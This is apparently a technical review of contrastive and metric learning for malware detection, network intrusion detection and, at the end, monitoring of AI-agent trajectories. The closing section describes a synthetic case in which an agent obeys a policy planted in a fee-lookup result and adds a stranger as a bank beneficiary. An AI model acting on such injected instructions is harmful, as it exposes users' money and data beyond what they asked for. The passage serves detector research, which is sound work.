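Suppose a collection contains ransomware A, ransomware B from a different family, and a benign backup tool. All three list folders, encrypt data and write files. Ransomware A also deletes existing backups. Ransomware B and the backup tool both send data over the network, ransomware B because it steals files before encrypting them and the backup tool because it stores its copies online. In a sandbox, both kinds of ransomware overwrite documents and leave a ransom note, while the backup tool does nothing until someone schedules a backup.

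Four common sources of similarity sort these programs differently:

| Source of similarity | A and B | A and the backup tool | B and the backup tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or benign label | alike | different | different |
| Malware family | different | different | different |
| Identical capabilities | different | different | alike |
| Run-time behaviour | alike | different | different |

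If examples are labelled only as malicious or benign, the encoder can put A and B at the same point, so an analyst can't use the embedding to tell which family has infected a network. The encoder also needs a cue other than encryption to separate the backup tool from the malware, and it can use any cue that works on the training data.

With family labels, every pair in the example is negative. Training then does not favour placing A closer to B than to the backup tool, so a new ransomware family could easily have a benign program as its nearest neighbour.

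B and the backup tool have identical capability lists, so a detector that relies on this distance either misses B or flags the backup tool. A graded measure doesn't help. The Jaccard similarity of two lists is the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items across both. It is 3/5 = 0.6 for A and B, but 1 for B and the backup tool.

Run-time behaviour gives the most useful answer in this case, but only because the backup tool was idle. During a real backup, the tool would look more like ransomware. Malware can also detect a sandbox and may wait weeks before doing any harm, as Klynne and Åqvist (2025) note in *Don’t Judge a Malware by its Binary*. A dormant copy of B would resemble the idle backup tool.

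### Capabilities as the measure of similarity

Rudd and colleagues combined capabilities with the malicious-or-benign label. They took the capabilities from capa, a tool that disassembles a program (translates its machine code back into readable instructions) and then applies rules written by experts. Disassembly is slow and often fails on disguised code, so they wanted an encoder that approximates capa's results from measurements that are quick to extract.

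The contrastive loss needs a label for each pair of files, alike or not alike. These labels came from groups formed with MinHash, a technique that turns each file's capability list into a short code. Each code had 64 hash values in a single band, so two files normally shared a group only if all 64 values agreed. For lists with Jaccard similarity J, the chance of that is J⁶⁴, which is below 4 percent even at J = 0.95. In practice, "alike" meant having almost exactly the same capabilities.

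Because they split each group into a malicious and a benign part, no positive pair mixed malicious and benign files. In the example, B and the backup tool would become a negative pair, which is the comparison a detector needs. But this comparison rarely occurs in training, because each batch contained four files from each of only 20 groups, out of roughly 100,000. The chance that both halves of a split group land in the same batch is about 19 in 100,000 per pass through the data, or 0.6 percent over the maximum of 30 passes.

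A second loss uses the degrees of similarity that grouping the files discards. It ranks the files in a batch by the Jaccard similarity of their capabilities and again by their closeness in the embedding, then rewards a high Spearman correlation between the two rankings. This loss ignores the malicious-or-benign label, so it would pull B towards the backup tool, which has the same capability list.

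Rudd and colleagues trained the encoders on EMBER's 2018 edition, five times for each loss, and then froze them. They tested detection on EMBER and on SOREL-20M, a much larger collection from a different source. They also tested family naming on EMBER, using a nearest-neighbour search, and tagging on SOREL-20M, using 11 attributes. The table gives the ROC-AUC on SOREL-20M for detection and four of the attributes. A dropper is malware that installs other malware, and a packed file hides its code by compressing or encrypting it.

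| Task | Contrastive | Rank correlation | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or benign | 0.973 | 0.948 | 0.976 |
| Ransomware | 0.977 | 0.959 | 0.978 |
| Spyware | 0.848 | 0.776 | 0.846 |
| Dropper | 0.819 | 0.773 | 0.824 |
| Packed | 0.783 | 0.742 | 0.779 |

Rank correlation alone also came last on both EMBER tasks, and a weighted sum of the two losses did best. The two losses used different definitions of similarity, and only the contrastive loss's definition included the malicious-or-benign label. The missing label could explain much of the rank loss's weakness at detection, so these results don't establish that the contrastive loss itself is better.

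On SOREL-20M, a decision-tree classifier using the uncompressed measurements had a ROC-AUC of 0.981, only 0.005 above the best embedding. The embeddings reduced the data from 172 to about 2.3 gigabytes. But on EMBER, none of the embeddings detected malware as well as the classifier using the uncompressed measurements.

Rudd and colleagues also tried replacing the capability groups with groups based on a structural fingerprint from VirusTotal and adding a cross-entropy loss on the malicious-or-benign label. The new embedding beat the original measurements at naming families but still did not beat them at detection. The extra loss also made the embedding more vulnerable in one of two tests of whether attackers could evade detection by modifying malware without breaking it. In that test, the embeddings lost far more detections than the decision trees did, and the version with the extra loss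 missed every modified file. In the other test, some embeddings held up better than the trees. The plain contrastive version was comparatively robust in both.

### What later datasets changed

Researchers now have more labels for building pairs. According to its documentation, *EMBERSim*, a 2023 extension of EMBER, added family and behaviour tags and a list of the 100 most similar files for each file. In EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues provide seven kinds of labels and tags. About 733,000 files have at least one of 118 behaviour tags, such as "ransomware" or "worm", so a researcher could define partial similarity without disassembling the files. But these tags come from the names that antivirus products give to files, whereas capa examines the code.

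About 16 percent of the malicious files in EMBER2024's training and test sets have no family label. An unlabelled file can't safely serve as a negative for any family, since it may belong to that family. Of the 6,787 families, 3,124 have five files or fewer, and the smallest provide few positive pairs or none.

Family tags can also give away whether a file is malicious, because only malware has a family. Prasad and Chawla (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection*, trained decision trees on EMBER and counted how many of a file's 100 nearest neighbours shared its malicious-or-benign label. On average 72 did. When they added the family tag to the inputs, the number rose to 98, close to the near-perfect result they report for EMBERSim, but a new file has no such tag. Without the tag, embeddings from a neural network trained to predict the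 malicious-or-benign label averaged 94.5 matching neighbours, compared with 79 for an autoencoder trained without labels. Training on the label had a large effect on which files became neighbours, although the two networks also differed in design.

### Predicting behaviour from the file

Klynne and Åqvist asked whether an encoder could, without running a file, place it near others that behave similarly. Working with the security company Recorded Future, they collected sandbox reports on 2,000 files from each of 20 malware families. They flattened each report into a list of text strings and scored the words with BM25, a search engine formula that gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. They compared reports by the cosine similarity of the resulting vectors and used a clustering algorithm to divide the files into 60 groups. They then trained the encoder with a triplet loss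 to place files from the same group close together, using only the static measurements from the EMBER format as input.

When Klynne and Åqvist trained the encoder on family labels, a nearest-neighbour classifier on its embeddings reached an F1 of 96 to 97.5 percent across various settings. When they used the same method with behaviour groups as labels, the classifier reached only 54 to 56 percent. The second embedding still arranged files mainly by family. A file's ten nearest neighbours had reports only slightly more similar to its own than ten random members of its family did.

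The thesis concludes that static measurements contain too little information about behaviour. That is plausible, since some malware downloads its harmful code only after it starts, but the behaviour groups were also weak targets. Two reports from the same group had an average similarity of 0.123, compared with 0.099 for two from the same family and 0.016 for two random ones. The standard deviations for groups and families were about 0.1, so the groups captured little beyond the family. In a test with ten families, the usual measure of cluster quality was best at about ten clusters. Klynne and Åqvist chose three times as many clusters as families to get finer distinctions, so some of the boundaries may be arbitrary.

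The text comparison also mixed behaviour with names. The example report in the thesis contains the family name "ramnit" in file names and in fields where the sandbox records its own verdict. Two reports that share a rare name become more similar even if the programs did different things. The strings also include file sizes and network addresses, which can vary even when the program's behaviour doesn't. Removing the names and repeating the clustering would show how much of the similarity came from behaviour. A second check would be to predict the groups from new sandbox reports. If that also failed, the problem would be the groups, not the static measurements.

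### Hard negatives and wrong labels

Even with a good definition of similarity, most possible triplets already satisfy the margin. Hard-negative mining looks for those that don't. Deshagouni and colleagues use a version called batch-hard mining, with batches of 64 files and a margin of 0.2. Suppose that an anchor has two files with its own label at distances 0.3 and 0.5, and three with other labels at 0.4, 0.6 and 1.1. The procedure is:

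1. Compute the distance between every two files in the batch.
2. For each anchor, select the farthest file with the same label, here at 0.5.
3. Select the closest file with a different label, here at 0.4.
4. Compute the triplet loss, 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.3, and update the encoder.
5. Repeat with the next batch, because the update changes which files are hardest.

Half of the six possible triplets in this example have zero loss, so a randomly chosen triplet would often provide no training signal. Mining finds comparisons like the one between ransomware B and the backup tool, if both are in the batch.

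A mislabelled file looks exactly like a hard negative. Suppose a batch has 32 malicious files and 32 files labelled benign, one of which is really ransomware. If the encoder already separates the classes fairly well, it places this file among the malicious ones. The file is then the closest "negative" for each malicious anchor and the farthest "positive" for each of the 31 truly benign anchors, and it is also an anchor once itself. With hard mining, the one wrong label therefore affects all 64 triplets, compared with about 3 if the triplets were random. These triplets all train the encoder to move the ransomware out of the malicious cluster and into the benign one.

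Klynne and Åqvist describe this danger and how the face-recognition system FaceNet addresses it, by using semi-hard negatives. These are farther from the anchor than the positive, but by less than the margin. In the numerical example, the positive at 0.3 is paired with the negative at 0.4, and the positive at 0.5 with the negative at 0.6. A mislabelled file deep inside the anchor's cluster is usually closer to the anchor than the positive is, so the rule skips it. The rule also skips genuine negatives that are just as close, and it can still select a mislabelled file when the positive is closer.

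A safer method is to use easier examples. Rudd and colleagues, in a shorter version of their paper, discuss fuzzy hashes, which give similar codes to files with similar content. Their matches are correct about 99.8 percent of the time, but they miss many related pairs. A random file makes a fairly reliable negative, because few files resemble any given one. Pairs chosen this way contain few errors, but they rarely include hard cases such as a backup tool that looks like ransomware.

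Mining can lead to overfitting even when the labels are correct. Deshagouni and colleagues tested on families absent from training and found that batch-hard mining alone tended to overfit to the boundaries between the training families. They added a loss that represents each family by four learned reference points, so that one family can have several typical forms.

### When antivirus products disagree

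Label errors affect a larger share of pairs than of individual files. If 10 percent of family labels are wrong and the errors are independent, 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent of positive pairs contain at least one wrongly labelled file. Negative pairs are affected less, because a file with the wrong family label usually still differs from a random file of another family. The malicious-or-benign label is also less sensitive to family naming errors, since a malicious file remains malicious whichever family it belongs to.

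The errors in antivirus labels aren't independent. *ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) gives a fictitious scan of Andromeda, a malware family with several names, in which two products label the file Andromeda, two Gamarue, one Androm and one Wauchos. If six files of this family each got their label from a different one of these products, only 2 of the 15 pairs would have matching names, and training would push the other 13 apart. Placeholder names have the opposite effect. McAfee uses "Artemis" when it can't determine a more specific family, so if Artemis were treated as a family, unrelated files would be treated as positive pairs.

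The ClarAVy tool merges names that often occur together, ignores known placeholders and counts products that share technology as one vote. It also estimates how often each product confuses one family with another. On two reference collections, it was 8 and 12 percentage points more accurate than the previous leading tool.

Agreement between such tools is still weak evidence, because they rely on the same antivirus products. In *AndroTruth*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 8,172 malicious Android apps from 187 families and took the family names from analysts' published reports. ClarAVy and an older tool, AVClass2, agreed with each other but not with the analysts on 25.4 percent of the apps that both tools could name. Two classifiers scored above 96 percent when trained and tested on the analysts' labels, but accuracy fell to about 60 percent when they were trained on antivirus labels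 and tested on the analysts' labels.

That fall overstates the damage to metric learning. If antivirus products give every app in a family the same wrong name, a classifier gets all of them wrong, but each pair within the family is still positive. Pairs change only when the labels split a family or merge it with another. Bai and colleagues found that keeping only ClarAVy's high-confidence labels could improve how apps were grouped, but couldn't replace the analysts' labels for exact names. Analysts make mistakes too. Kaspersky and IBM gave one app different family names and described different behaviour, so Bai and colleagues left it out.

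Label errors also tend to affect the files that matter most to hard-negative mining. *LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark of Android malware over time, warns that errors that depend on a file's features do more harm than errors spread evenly. New malware is one example. If Joyce and colleagues had labelled the files in EMBER2024 on the first day, they would have marked as benign all the malicious files that no product detected at first. A later scan corrects such labels. Requiring more products to agree also helps, but in LAMDA, products agreed strongly on only a small fraction of malware, and those apps had more distinctive features. A strict threshold therefore produces pairs with more accurate labels, but these pairs are easier to separate than the files a detector will encounter.

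## Training without malicious examples

Somebody has to notice an attack before it can be labelled, even unreliably. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Network Intrusion Detection using Augmented Negative Pairs* (Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues, 2025) points out that a newly built network has no labelled attacks, and that models trained on labelled traffic from other networks generalise poorly to it. Attacks are also rare. Lycos2017 contains more than a million benign flows, but only 11 flows in its smallest attack class. Researchers have therefore tried to train mostly on benign or unlabelled traffic, which is plentiful, using assumptions in place of the missing labels. Some train an encoder to recognise altered copies of a flow or to fill in its hidden parts. Others combine a few known attacks with a large amount of unlabelled data.

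### Recognising a copy

The usual contrastive method makes an altered copy of every example in a batch and trains the encoder to pick out an anchor's own copy from everything else. Its loss is called InfoNCE. In the notation of the supervised contrastive loss (SupCon), with zᵢ′ for the embedding of the anchor's copy and A(i) for all the other examples in the batch, the loss for anchor i is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(zᵢ·zᵢ′/τ) / Σ_{a∈A(i)} exp(zᵢ·z_a/τ) ]

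InfoNCE is SupCon with an example's copy as its only positive. It therefore needs no labels, but it treats every other example as a negative, regardless of class.

Suppose the anchor is a nightly backup. Its similarity is 0.9 to its copy, 0.8 to another night's backup, and 0.2 and 0 to two unrelated flows. At τ = 0.1, the copy's share of the total is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Because the temperature is low, 99.7 percent of the push on the three negatives falls on the other backup. A random negative of the same kind as the anchor thus does the same sort of harm as a mislabelled file in hard-negative mining. If all the training traffic is benign, every pair of flows that the loss pushes apart is benign.

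Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced InfoNCE in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). They used a later piece of the same sequence as the positive and random draws as the negatives. They showed that a model trained this way estimates a density ratio, which is how much more likely an example is as the anchor's partner than as a random draw. They also proved that lowering the loss raises a lower bound on mutual information, the amount that one part of the data reveals about another. The review *Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020) warned that raising mutual information does not guarantee a useful embedding. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) showed that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. Their corrected version estimates it accurately but produced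 no better embeddings, and they attribute the benefit of contrastive training to the density ratios. What the encoder learns therefore depends on how the designer makes the pairs.

Some work described as self-supervised uses labels. *Towards Low-Latency and Adaptive Ransomware Detection Using Contrastive Learning* (Pan, Shu and Alemayoh, 2025) trains a detector on hardware traces of running programs. Each positive is either a trace from the anchor's class or a time-altered copy of the anchor, and each negative comes from the opposite class, so training requires malicious examples. On 2,100 traces, half of them from six ransomware families, the detector averaged 95.9 percent accuracy with a random 80/20 split. When it was trained on three families and tested on the other three, its accuracy was 81.0 percent before retraining. The second figure is more useful because a random split puts every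 family in both the training and test sets.

### Altering a flow without changing what it is

A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after cropping or recolouring. A flow record is a row of measurements that depend on one another, and a person can't easily see whether an altered row still describes the same activity. If the alteration changes the number of packets but not the number of bytes, the row may describe a connection that no network could carry. If it changes the timing, it may remove the only sign of an attack that works by sending data very slowly, and training on such copies makes the encoder ignore that sign.

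In *An Investigation into the Performance of Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Methods*, Fard, Schalau and Wunder (2025) measured how much the alteration matters. They trained on benign flows with five methods that use positives but no negatives, including BYOL, SimSiam and VICReg. Without negatives, an encoder could place copies of a flow close together by mapping every flow to the same point, so each method needs a safeguard. SimSiam treats one copy's embedding as a fixed target while it adjusts the other. VICReg requires every coordinate of the embedding to keep a minimum variance across the batch.

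Fard and colleagues tuned all ninety combinations of the five methods, three encoder designs and six alterations. Their alarm score is an embedding's distance from the average benign embedding. The table shows the ROC-AUC of two methods with the same encoder on UNSW-NB15, a public network traffic dataset.

| Alteration | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the positions of the measurements | 0.520 | 0.551 |
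| Swap in values from other flows | 0.629 | 0.597 |
| Split the measurements into overlapping subsets | 0.634 | 0.569 |
| Blend the embedding with another flow's | 0.644 | 0.591 |
| Set some measurements to zero | 0.649 | 0.762 |
| Add random noise | 0.703 | 0.712 |

With shuffled positions, BYOL was barely better than guessing. No single alteration was best in every case. On UNSW-NB15, the best combination, VICReg with subsets, scored 0.786, while a plain autoencoder scored 0.793. On the second dataset, 5G-NIDD, the autoencoder again scored slightly higher, at 0.932 against 0.925. These gaps are smaller than the variation between runs, so the autoencoder, a much simpler method, performed about as well.

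Fard and colleagues suspect that their scoring rule is partly to blame. That is plausible because none of the five methods pulls different benign flows together, so distance to a single centre may be a poor score for them. They also acknowledge that their alterations do not preserve a flow's function and can produce unrealistic samples.

Another option is to find two real views of the same flow. Fard and colleagues mention earlier work that splits a flow's packets into smaller flows and uses one as the copy of another. *FlowCLIP* (Choi, 2026) pairs each flow with the domain name of the server it contacts. One encoder takes the sizes, directions and timing of up to 30 packets, and a second takes the name. An InfoNCE loss trains them to match flows with names in both directions. Two flows to the same site share a name, so the pull towards that name offsets much of the push between them.

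Choi trained on one week of traffic from an internet provider, froze the encoder and added a linear classifier that predicts the domain. Accuracy was 81.4 percent in the second week and 69.6 percent in the fourth. A nearest-neighbour search on the raw measurements reached 71.2 and 68.2 percent in the same weeks, so most of the encoder's advantage disappeared within two weeks. On traffic from human users in a different dataset, the frozen encoder had a weighted F1 of 81.9 percent, compared with 71.2 percent for a model trained from scratch. On traffic from scripts, the encoder scored lower than that model, with 91.9 percent against 94.9. Choi did not test the encoder on attacks.

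### Filling in hidden bytes

Masked prediction hides part of an input and trains the encoder to reconstruct it from the rest. It assumes that the visible part contains information about the hidden part, which secure encryption is supposed to prevent. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) investigated what an encoder can still learn from encrypted traffic. Their task is recognising which application produced the traffic, so the results concern the training methods but do not show how well they separate malicious from benign flows.

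Liu and colleagues first measured the entropy, or unpredictability, of the bytes in packet contents. In their three main datasets it was 7.95 to 7.97 bits per byte, out of a maximum of 8. The little structure they found was mostly in unencrypted fields, such as record headers and the opening messages in which two computers agree on how to encrypt. It was strongest between neighbouring bytes. In the encrypted parts, knowing one byte barely helped to predict another.

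They then scrambled parts of the input. On CSTNET, a collection of web traffic, their best model received the first five packets of each flow and identified the correct application 90.4 percent of the time. Shuffling the contents of the last four packets reduced accuracy only slightly, to 89.0 percent. Shuffling only the first packet reduced it to 61.1 percent, about the same as with random bytes in all five packets (60.6 percent). In this dataset, the first packet can contain an unencrypted reply from the server.

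Existing models exploit this structure poorly. ET-BERT splits the bytes a, b, c, d into the overlapping units ab, bc and cd. When it hides bc, both missing bytes are still visible in the neighbouring units, so the model can copy them instead of learning how different bytes relate. YaTC hides whole patches, including the neighbouring bytes that would be most informative. Its loss also treats bytes as quantities. If a hidden byte is equally likely to be 0 or 200, the guess that minimises the expected loss is 100, which is never correct.

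Liu and colleagues built two alternatives. ByteBERT hides 15 percent of individual bytes at a time and predicts them. TrafficDCNet predicts the next byte and learns how to group bytes as it trains. Their third model, AlignTraffic, combines the two and adds a contrastive loss, which treats the two encoders' embeddings of the same unaltered flow as positives and embeddings of other flows as negatives. This avoids the problem of altering traffic safely, because the two views come from different encoders applied to the same data. AlignTraffic also learns to distinguish matching pairs of views from similar but mismatched ones, and it continues to predict hidden bytes.

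The table gives macro F1 in percent on CSTNET and on ISCX-Direct, a collection recorded without a VPN. With a frozen encoder, only the final classifier learns from labels, so the score reflects the quality of the embedding produced by self-supervised training. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole model with labels. The last row shows the best of several decision-tree methods, which used hand-extracted fields.

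| Model | CSTNET, frozen | CSTNET, fine-tuned | ISCX-Direct, frozen | ISCX-Direct, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 11.5 | 60.0 | 3.8 | 56.9 |
| YaTC | 35.8 | 74.4 | 55.1 | 61.3 |
| NetMamba | 11.8 | 77.1 | 24.5 | 65.6 |
| ByteBERT | 48.9 | 86.2 | 62.6 | 77.4 |
| TrafficDCNet | 58.8 | 86.0 | 63.7 | 67.7 |
| AlignTraffic | 64.2 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 83.9 |
| Decision trees | – | 58.5 | – | 69.1 |

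A detector that compares distances without further training depends on the frozen embedding, and the frozen scores are much lower than the fine-tuned ones. ET-BERT's fine-tuned score comes mostly from the labels. In its frozen embedding of CSTNET, only 6.5 percent of a flow's five nearest neighbours came from the same application, compared with 61.7 percent for ByteBERT and 72.7 percent for AlignTraffic.

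Contrasting the two views raised the frozen score by 5.4 points over the better single encoder on CSTNET, but by only 1.3 points on ISCX-Direct. After fine-tuning, the gains were 3.0 points on CSTNET and 6.5 on ISCX-Direct. When Liu and colleagues removed the contrastive and matching losses from AlignTraffic's training, the frozen score on ISCX-Direct fell from 65.0 to 48.4. Without masked prediction, it fell to 26.4, so masked prediction contributed more. The same experiment on CSTNET is less reliable, because two of its rows have identical fine-tuned scores and frozen scores exactly 20 points apart, which looks like a copying error.

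All these scores come from inputs without addresses and ports. When Liu and colleagues left these fields in, ET-BERT's fine-tuned macro F1 on CSTNET rose from 60.04 to 85.23 percent, and YaTC's from 74.42 to 92.92. Many combinations of addresses and ports occurred with only one application, so a model could identify the application from them without learning anything about its behaviour. The same problem can occur with attack data. The labels in CICIDS2017 are based on addresses, so an encoder that receives addresses can reproduce them without learning how attacks behave.

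The method also fails when traffic has little unencrypted structure. On traffic from Tor, a network that adds further layers of encryption, AlignTraffic's fine-tuned macro F1 fell to 25.8 percent, though no other method did better. On single packets from CSTNET, AlignTraffic reached 25.0 percent and the decision trees reached 63.7 percent. Most single packets contain little except encrypted data, but the trees at least received the remaining header fields in a usable form.

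### Altered flows as stand-ins for attacks

If a random alteration may change what a flow is, the altered flow could serve as an example of what benign traffic is not. Wilkie and colleagues built CLAN, short for Contrastive Learning using Augmented Negative pairs, on this reversal. Other benign flows are the positives, and distorted flows are the negatives. The procedure is:

1. Take a batch of B benign flows.
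2. Distort each one by replacing every measurement, with a fixed probability, by a random value between −b and b.
3. Pull the benign flows together, and push them away from the distorted ones up to a margin m.
4. After training, compute the average embedding of the benign training flows.
5. Raise an alarm for any new flow that lies too far from this average.

For benign flows x, distorted flows x̃, an encoder f and cosine distance d, the loss is

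L = (1/B) Σ_a [ Σ_{p≠a} d(f(x_a), f(x_p)) + Σ_n max(0, m − d(f(x_a), f(x̃_n))) ]

Wilkie and colleagues base CLAN's training on the assumption that each class forms one round cluster and that all clusters have the same spread. A flow's distance to a cluster's centre then rises with its average distance to the cluster's members, so training can use distances to the other flows in the batch before the centre is known. Detection also takes little compute, because CLAN computes one distance per new flow, while competing contrastive detectors search all the stored training flows for the nearest one.

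CLAD, the team's later loss, uses real attacks as the negatives. Wilkie and colleagues tested CLAN on Lycos2017, which they split as they did for CLAD, but they removed all attacks from the training half. They compared CLAN with seven self-supervised methods and eight anomaly detectors. The table shows the ROC-AUC of CLAN, SimSiam, CLDNN and DUAD on some of the attack classes. SimSiam, which trains without negatives, and CLDNN, which trains with them, had the next-highest means among the self-supervised methods that use different kinds of training. DUAD was the best of the anomaly detectors.

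| Attack class | CLAN | SimSiam | CLDNN | DUAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow HTTP test | 0.992 | 0.542 | 0.613 | 0.955 |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.963 | 0.766 | 0.849 | 0.943 |
| Brute force on a website | 0.908 | 0.786 | 0.785 | 0.865 |
| Botnet | 0.916 | 0.996 | 0.952 | 0.819 |
| SQL injection | 0.897 | 0.963 | 0.949 | 0.831 |
| Mean of 13 classes | 0.959 | 0.907 | 0.901 | 0.927 |

CLAN has the highest mean score, but it was the best self-supervised method on only three of the 13 classes. It was the worst of the eight methods on botnet traffic and SQL injection. Its main strength is that it never failed badly, whereas the other seven methods all scored between 0.51 and 0.63 on the slow HTTP attack. Excluding that class reduces CLAN's lead over SimSiam in mean score from 0.052 to 0.019. Wilkie and colleagues criticise older anomaly detectors for raising too many false alarms, but they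 report no false-positive rates in this comparison.

Fine-tuning on a few labelled examples removes most of CLAN's lead over the other methods. When Wilkie and colleagues added a linear layer and fine-tuned the models to predict the attack class, CLAN reached a macro F1 of 0.496 with 8 examples per class, compared with 0.483 for the next best method. With 1,024 examples per class, the scores were 0.739 and 0.735.

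It is doubtful that the distortions resemble real attacks. Replacing measurements independently breaks the relations between them, so an encoder can reject many distorted flows because they are impossible. A real attack has to travel over a real network, so its measurements must be consistent with each other. The distortions could still be useful if rejecting them forces the encoder to learn a narrow description of benign traffic, and the high scores on several attacks suggest that this partly works.

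Real attacks nevertheless seem to make better negatives. CLAD scored 0.998 on SQL injection, compared with CLAN's 0.897, although neither method was trained on that class. The comparison is only suggestive, because CLAD was trained on other web attacks, the two losses differ in some details, and the class is very small. A more direct test would be to train CLAN with distortions that preserve the relations between measurements and check whether detection improves.

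Real attacks may also have influenced CLAN's settings. Wilkie and colleagues chose the settings by cross-validation, removing attacks from each training portion but apparently not from the portion used for scoring. If so, labelled attacks helped to choose the range b and the replacement probability, which define the artificial attacks. A new network would have no labelled attacks for tuning these settings.

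The assumption of a single benign cluster is questionable too. Wilkinson and Thomson (2025), in *What Does Normal Even Mean?*, note that most intrusion datasets put all non-attack traffic into one class and that most researchers accept it unchanged. They applied several clustering methods to the benign traffic of three common datasets, and the methods divided it differently. An encoder can map varied traffic to one region, but a rare legitimate activity may still be far from the centre and cause false alarms.

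### Attacks hidden in the benign data

CLAN also needs training traffic that is entirely benign, which Wilkie and colleagues name as a limitation. An unnoticed attack in a batch would be a positive for every benign anchor, so the loss would pull it towards the centre, and similar attacks could later pass as benign. InfoNCE is less vulnerable to this during training because a flow's only positive is its own copy. But if a detector compares new flows with stored "benign" ones, the unnoticed attack would be among them, and similar attacks would still match it closely.

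Such contamination can come from attacks already under way during recording, misconfigured equipment or attackers who plant examples on purpose, according to *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (Nkashama, Masakuna and colleagues, 2024). *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026) calls the risk realistic for connected household and industrial devices, whose traffic researchers often collect from routers already in use. The description of *UniNet* (2025), a traffic model, allows for a small fraction of undiscovered attacks in the model's training data.

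When Nkashama and colleagues added attacks to the training data of six deep anomaly detectors, performance fell significantly. To counter this, they added a term to an autoencoder's loss that pulls all embeddings towards a learned centre, so that normal data form a denser cluster.

In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) clean the data before training the detector. They train an autoencoder for only ten rounds and, after each round, record the cosine similarity between every example and its reconstruction. This similarity tends to change more erratically for anomalies than for normal examples, so an outlier detector removes the examples with unusual changes. Unlike many rival methods, this one does not require the share of contaminated data, which people rarely know in practice.

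Across eight detectors and ten datasets, cleaning raised F1 by 11.2 percent on average. It kept at least 90 percent of the normal examples, but it removes some even from clean data. If the removed examples show rare but legitimate activity, the final detector may flag that activity later. The method also works poorly on heavily contaminated data because it depends on anomalies being rare. A flooding attack that produces thousands of similar flows could make anomalies common.

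### A few known attacks and a lot of unlabelled data

Positive-unlabelled learning trains on a small set of confirmed attacks, the positives, and a large unlabelled set that may contain both attacks and benign examples. Separating the two usually requires assuming that the confirmed attacks resemble the unlabelled ones and that attacks' share of the unlabelled set, π, is known or can be estimated.

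Averages show why π matters. If u is the average embedding of the unlabelled data, p that of the attacks and n that of the benign examples, then u = πp + (1 − π)n, and therefore

n = (u − πp) / (1 − π)

For a single coordinate with u = 0.2 and p = 0.8, the benign average is 0.12/0.9 = 0.13 if 10 percent of the mixture is attacks. A wrong estimate of 25 percent gives 0 instead. The formula also gives a wrong answer if the hidden attacks differ in kind from the confirmed ones, because p is then wrong.

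Hossain, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Representations for Malicious Content Detection via Contrastive Sampling*, combine this approach with a contrastive loss. They add confirmed positives to every batch, lower the temperature as training proceeds, and compute a vector like n above, but with two scaling constants in place of π and 1 − π. They also weight each example by one minus its highest predicted probability, which makes ambiguous examples count for more, although they write that such examples should count for less.

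The data contain no real malicious content. A language model generated 15,000 records of ten numbers each, and 1,000 of these were labelled positive. With the encoder frozen, the best classifiers reached 93.38 percent accuracy, and two of them had perfect recall. But the test set had 1,495 positives and 106 negatives, so labelling every example positive would also give 93.38 percent accuracy. Logistic regression did this. Gradient boosting, a decision-tree method, had the highest ROC-AUC, 0.729, but it identified only one negative correctly and missed three positives.

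The embedding thus contains some information about the classes, but a detector that flagged everything would match the reported accuracy. Such a detector would be useless on a real network, where most traffic is benign.

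## Embedding what an AI agent does over many steps

A file or a flow gives the encoder one record of fixed form. An agent's trajectory is a sequence that can run past a hundred steps, and the harm may lie in how the steps fit together. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, give an example from their collection of synthetic trajectories. A bank's user asks an agent to apply for a $10,000 loan and check the fees. The agent then

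1. checks the credit score
2. checks the account balance
3. looks up the fees, and finds in the result a supposed policy that requires sending sensitive information to an address at usbank-external.com
4. adds the owner of that address as a beneficiary.

Each action uses an ordinary banking tool, and adding a beneficiary is harmless when the customer asks for it. Here the instruction came from a fee lookup and the recipient is a stranger. A detector that receives only the fourth step can't determine who asked for it. The order of the steps also matters. An agent that emails an outsider after reading a confidential file may have leaked the file, but an email sent before the agent read the file can't contain what it read later.

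In another trajectory, a user at an oil company asks the agent to summarize an email thread and send the summary to two colleagues. The thread contains a request to forward a document to the company's audit address, and the agent's summary mentions a $5,000 transfer to a vendor. The wording resembles an attack, but every address belongs to the user's own company. Identical steps could be a leak if the user worked somewhere else.

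Pinjari and Saint-Germain conclude that legitimacy can be judged only with knowledge of the "world", meaning the user's identity, organisation and contacts. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), which describes a detector trained on the same collection, adds that the text of a step does not reveal whether a recipient is a known contact. As with the Superuser app, training can't separate a permitted action from a forbidden one unless the input contains the fact that distinguishes them. The argument is strongest for single steps. A whole trajectory usually includes the user's request, so some violations are visible in the record itself, such as adding a new beneficiary when the request was for a loan application.

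### Steps, reasoning and order

A designer can embed each step separately, which lets a detector identify the step where an attack began. Alternatively, the steps can be combined into one embedding, which is easier to compare with stored cases. The simplest way to combine them is averaging, but this dilutes rare events. Suppose every benign step has the embedding (1, 0) and a hijacked step has (0, 1). A trajectory with one hijacked step out of six has a cosine similarity of 5/√26 = 0.98 to an entirely benign one. With one out of twenty, the similarity is 0.999. Averaging also discards the order of the steps.

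*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) tests several of these choices on a related problem, predicting whether an agent will complete its task. An agent can complete its task and still do something malicious, such as leaking a file, but the experiments show how much information remains in a trajectory without the agent's reasoning.

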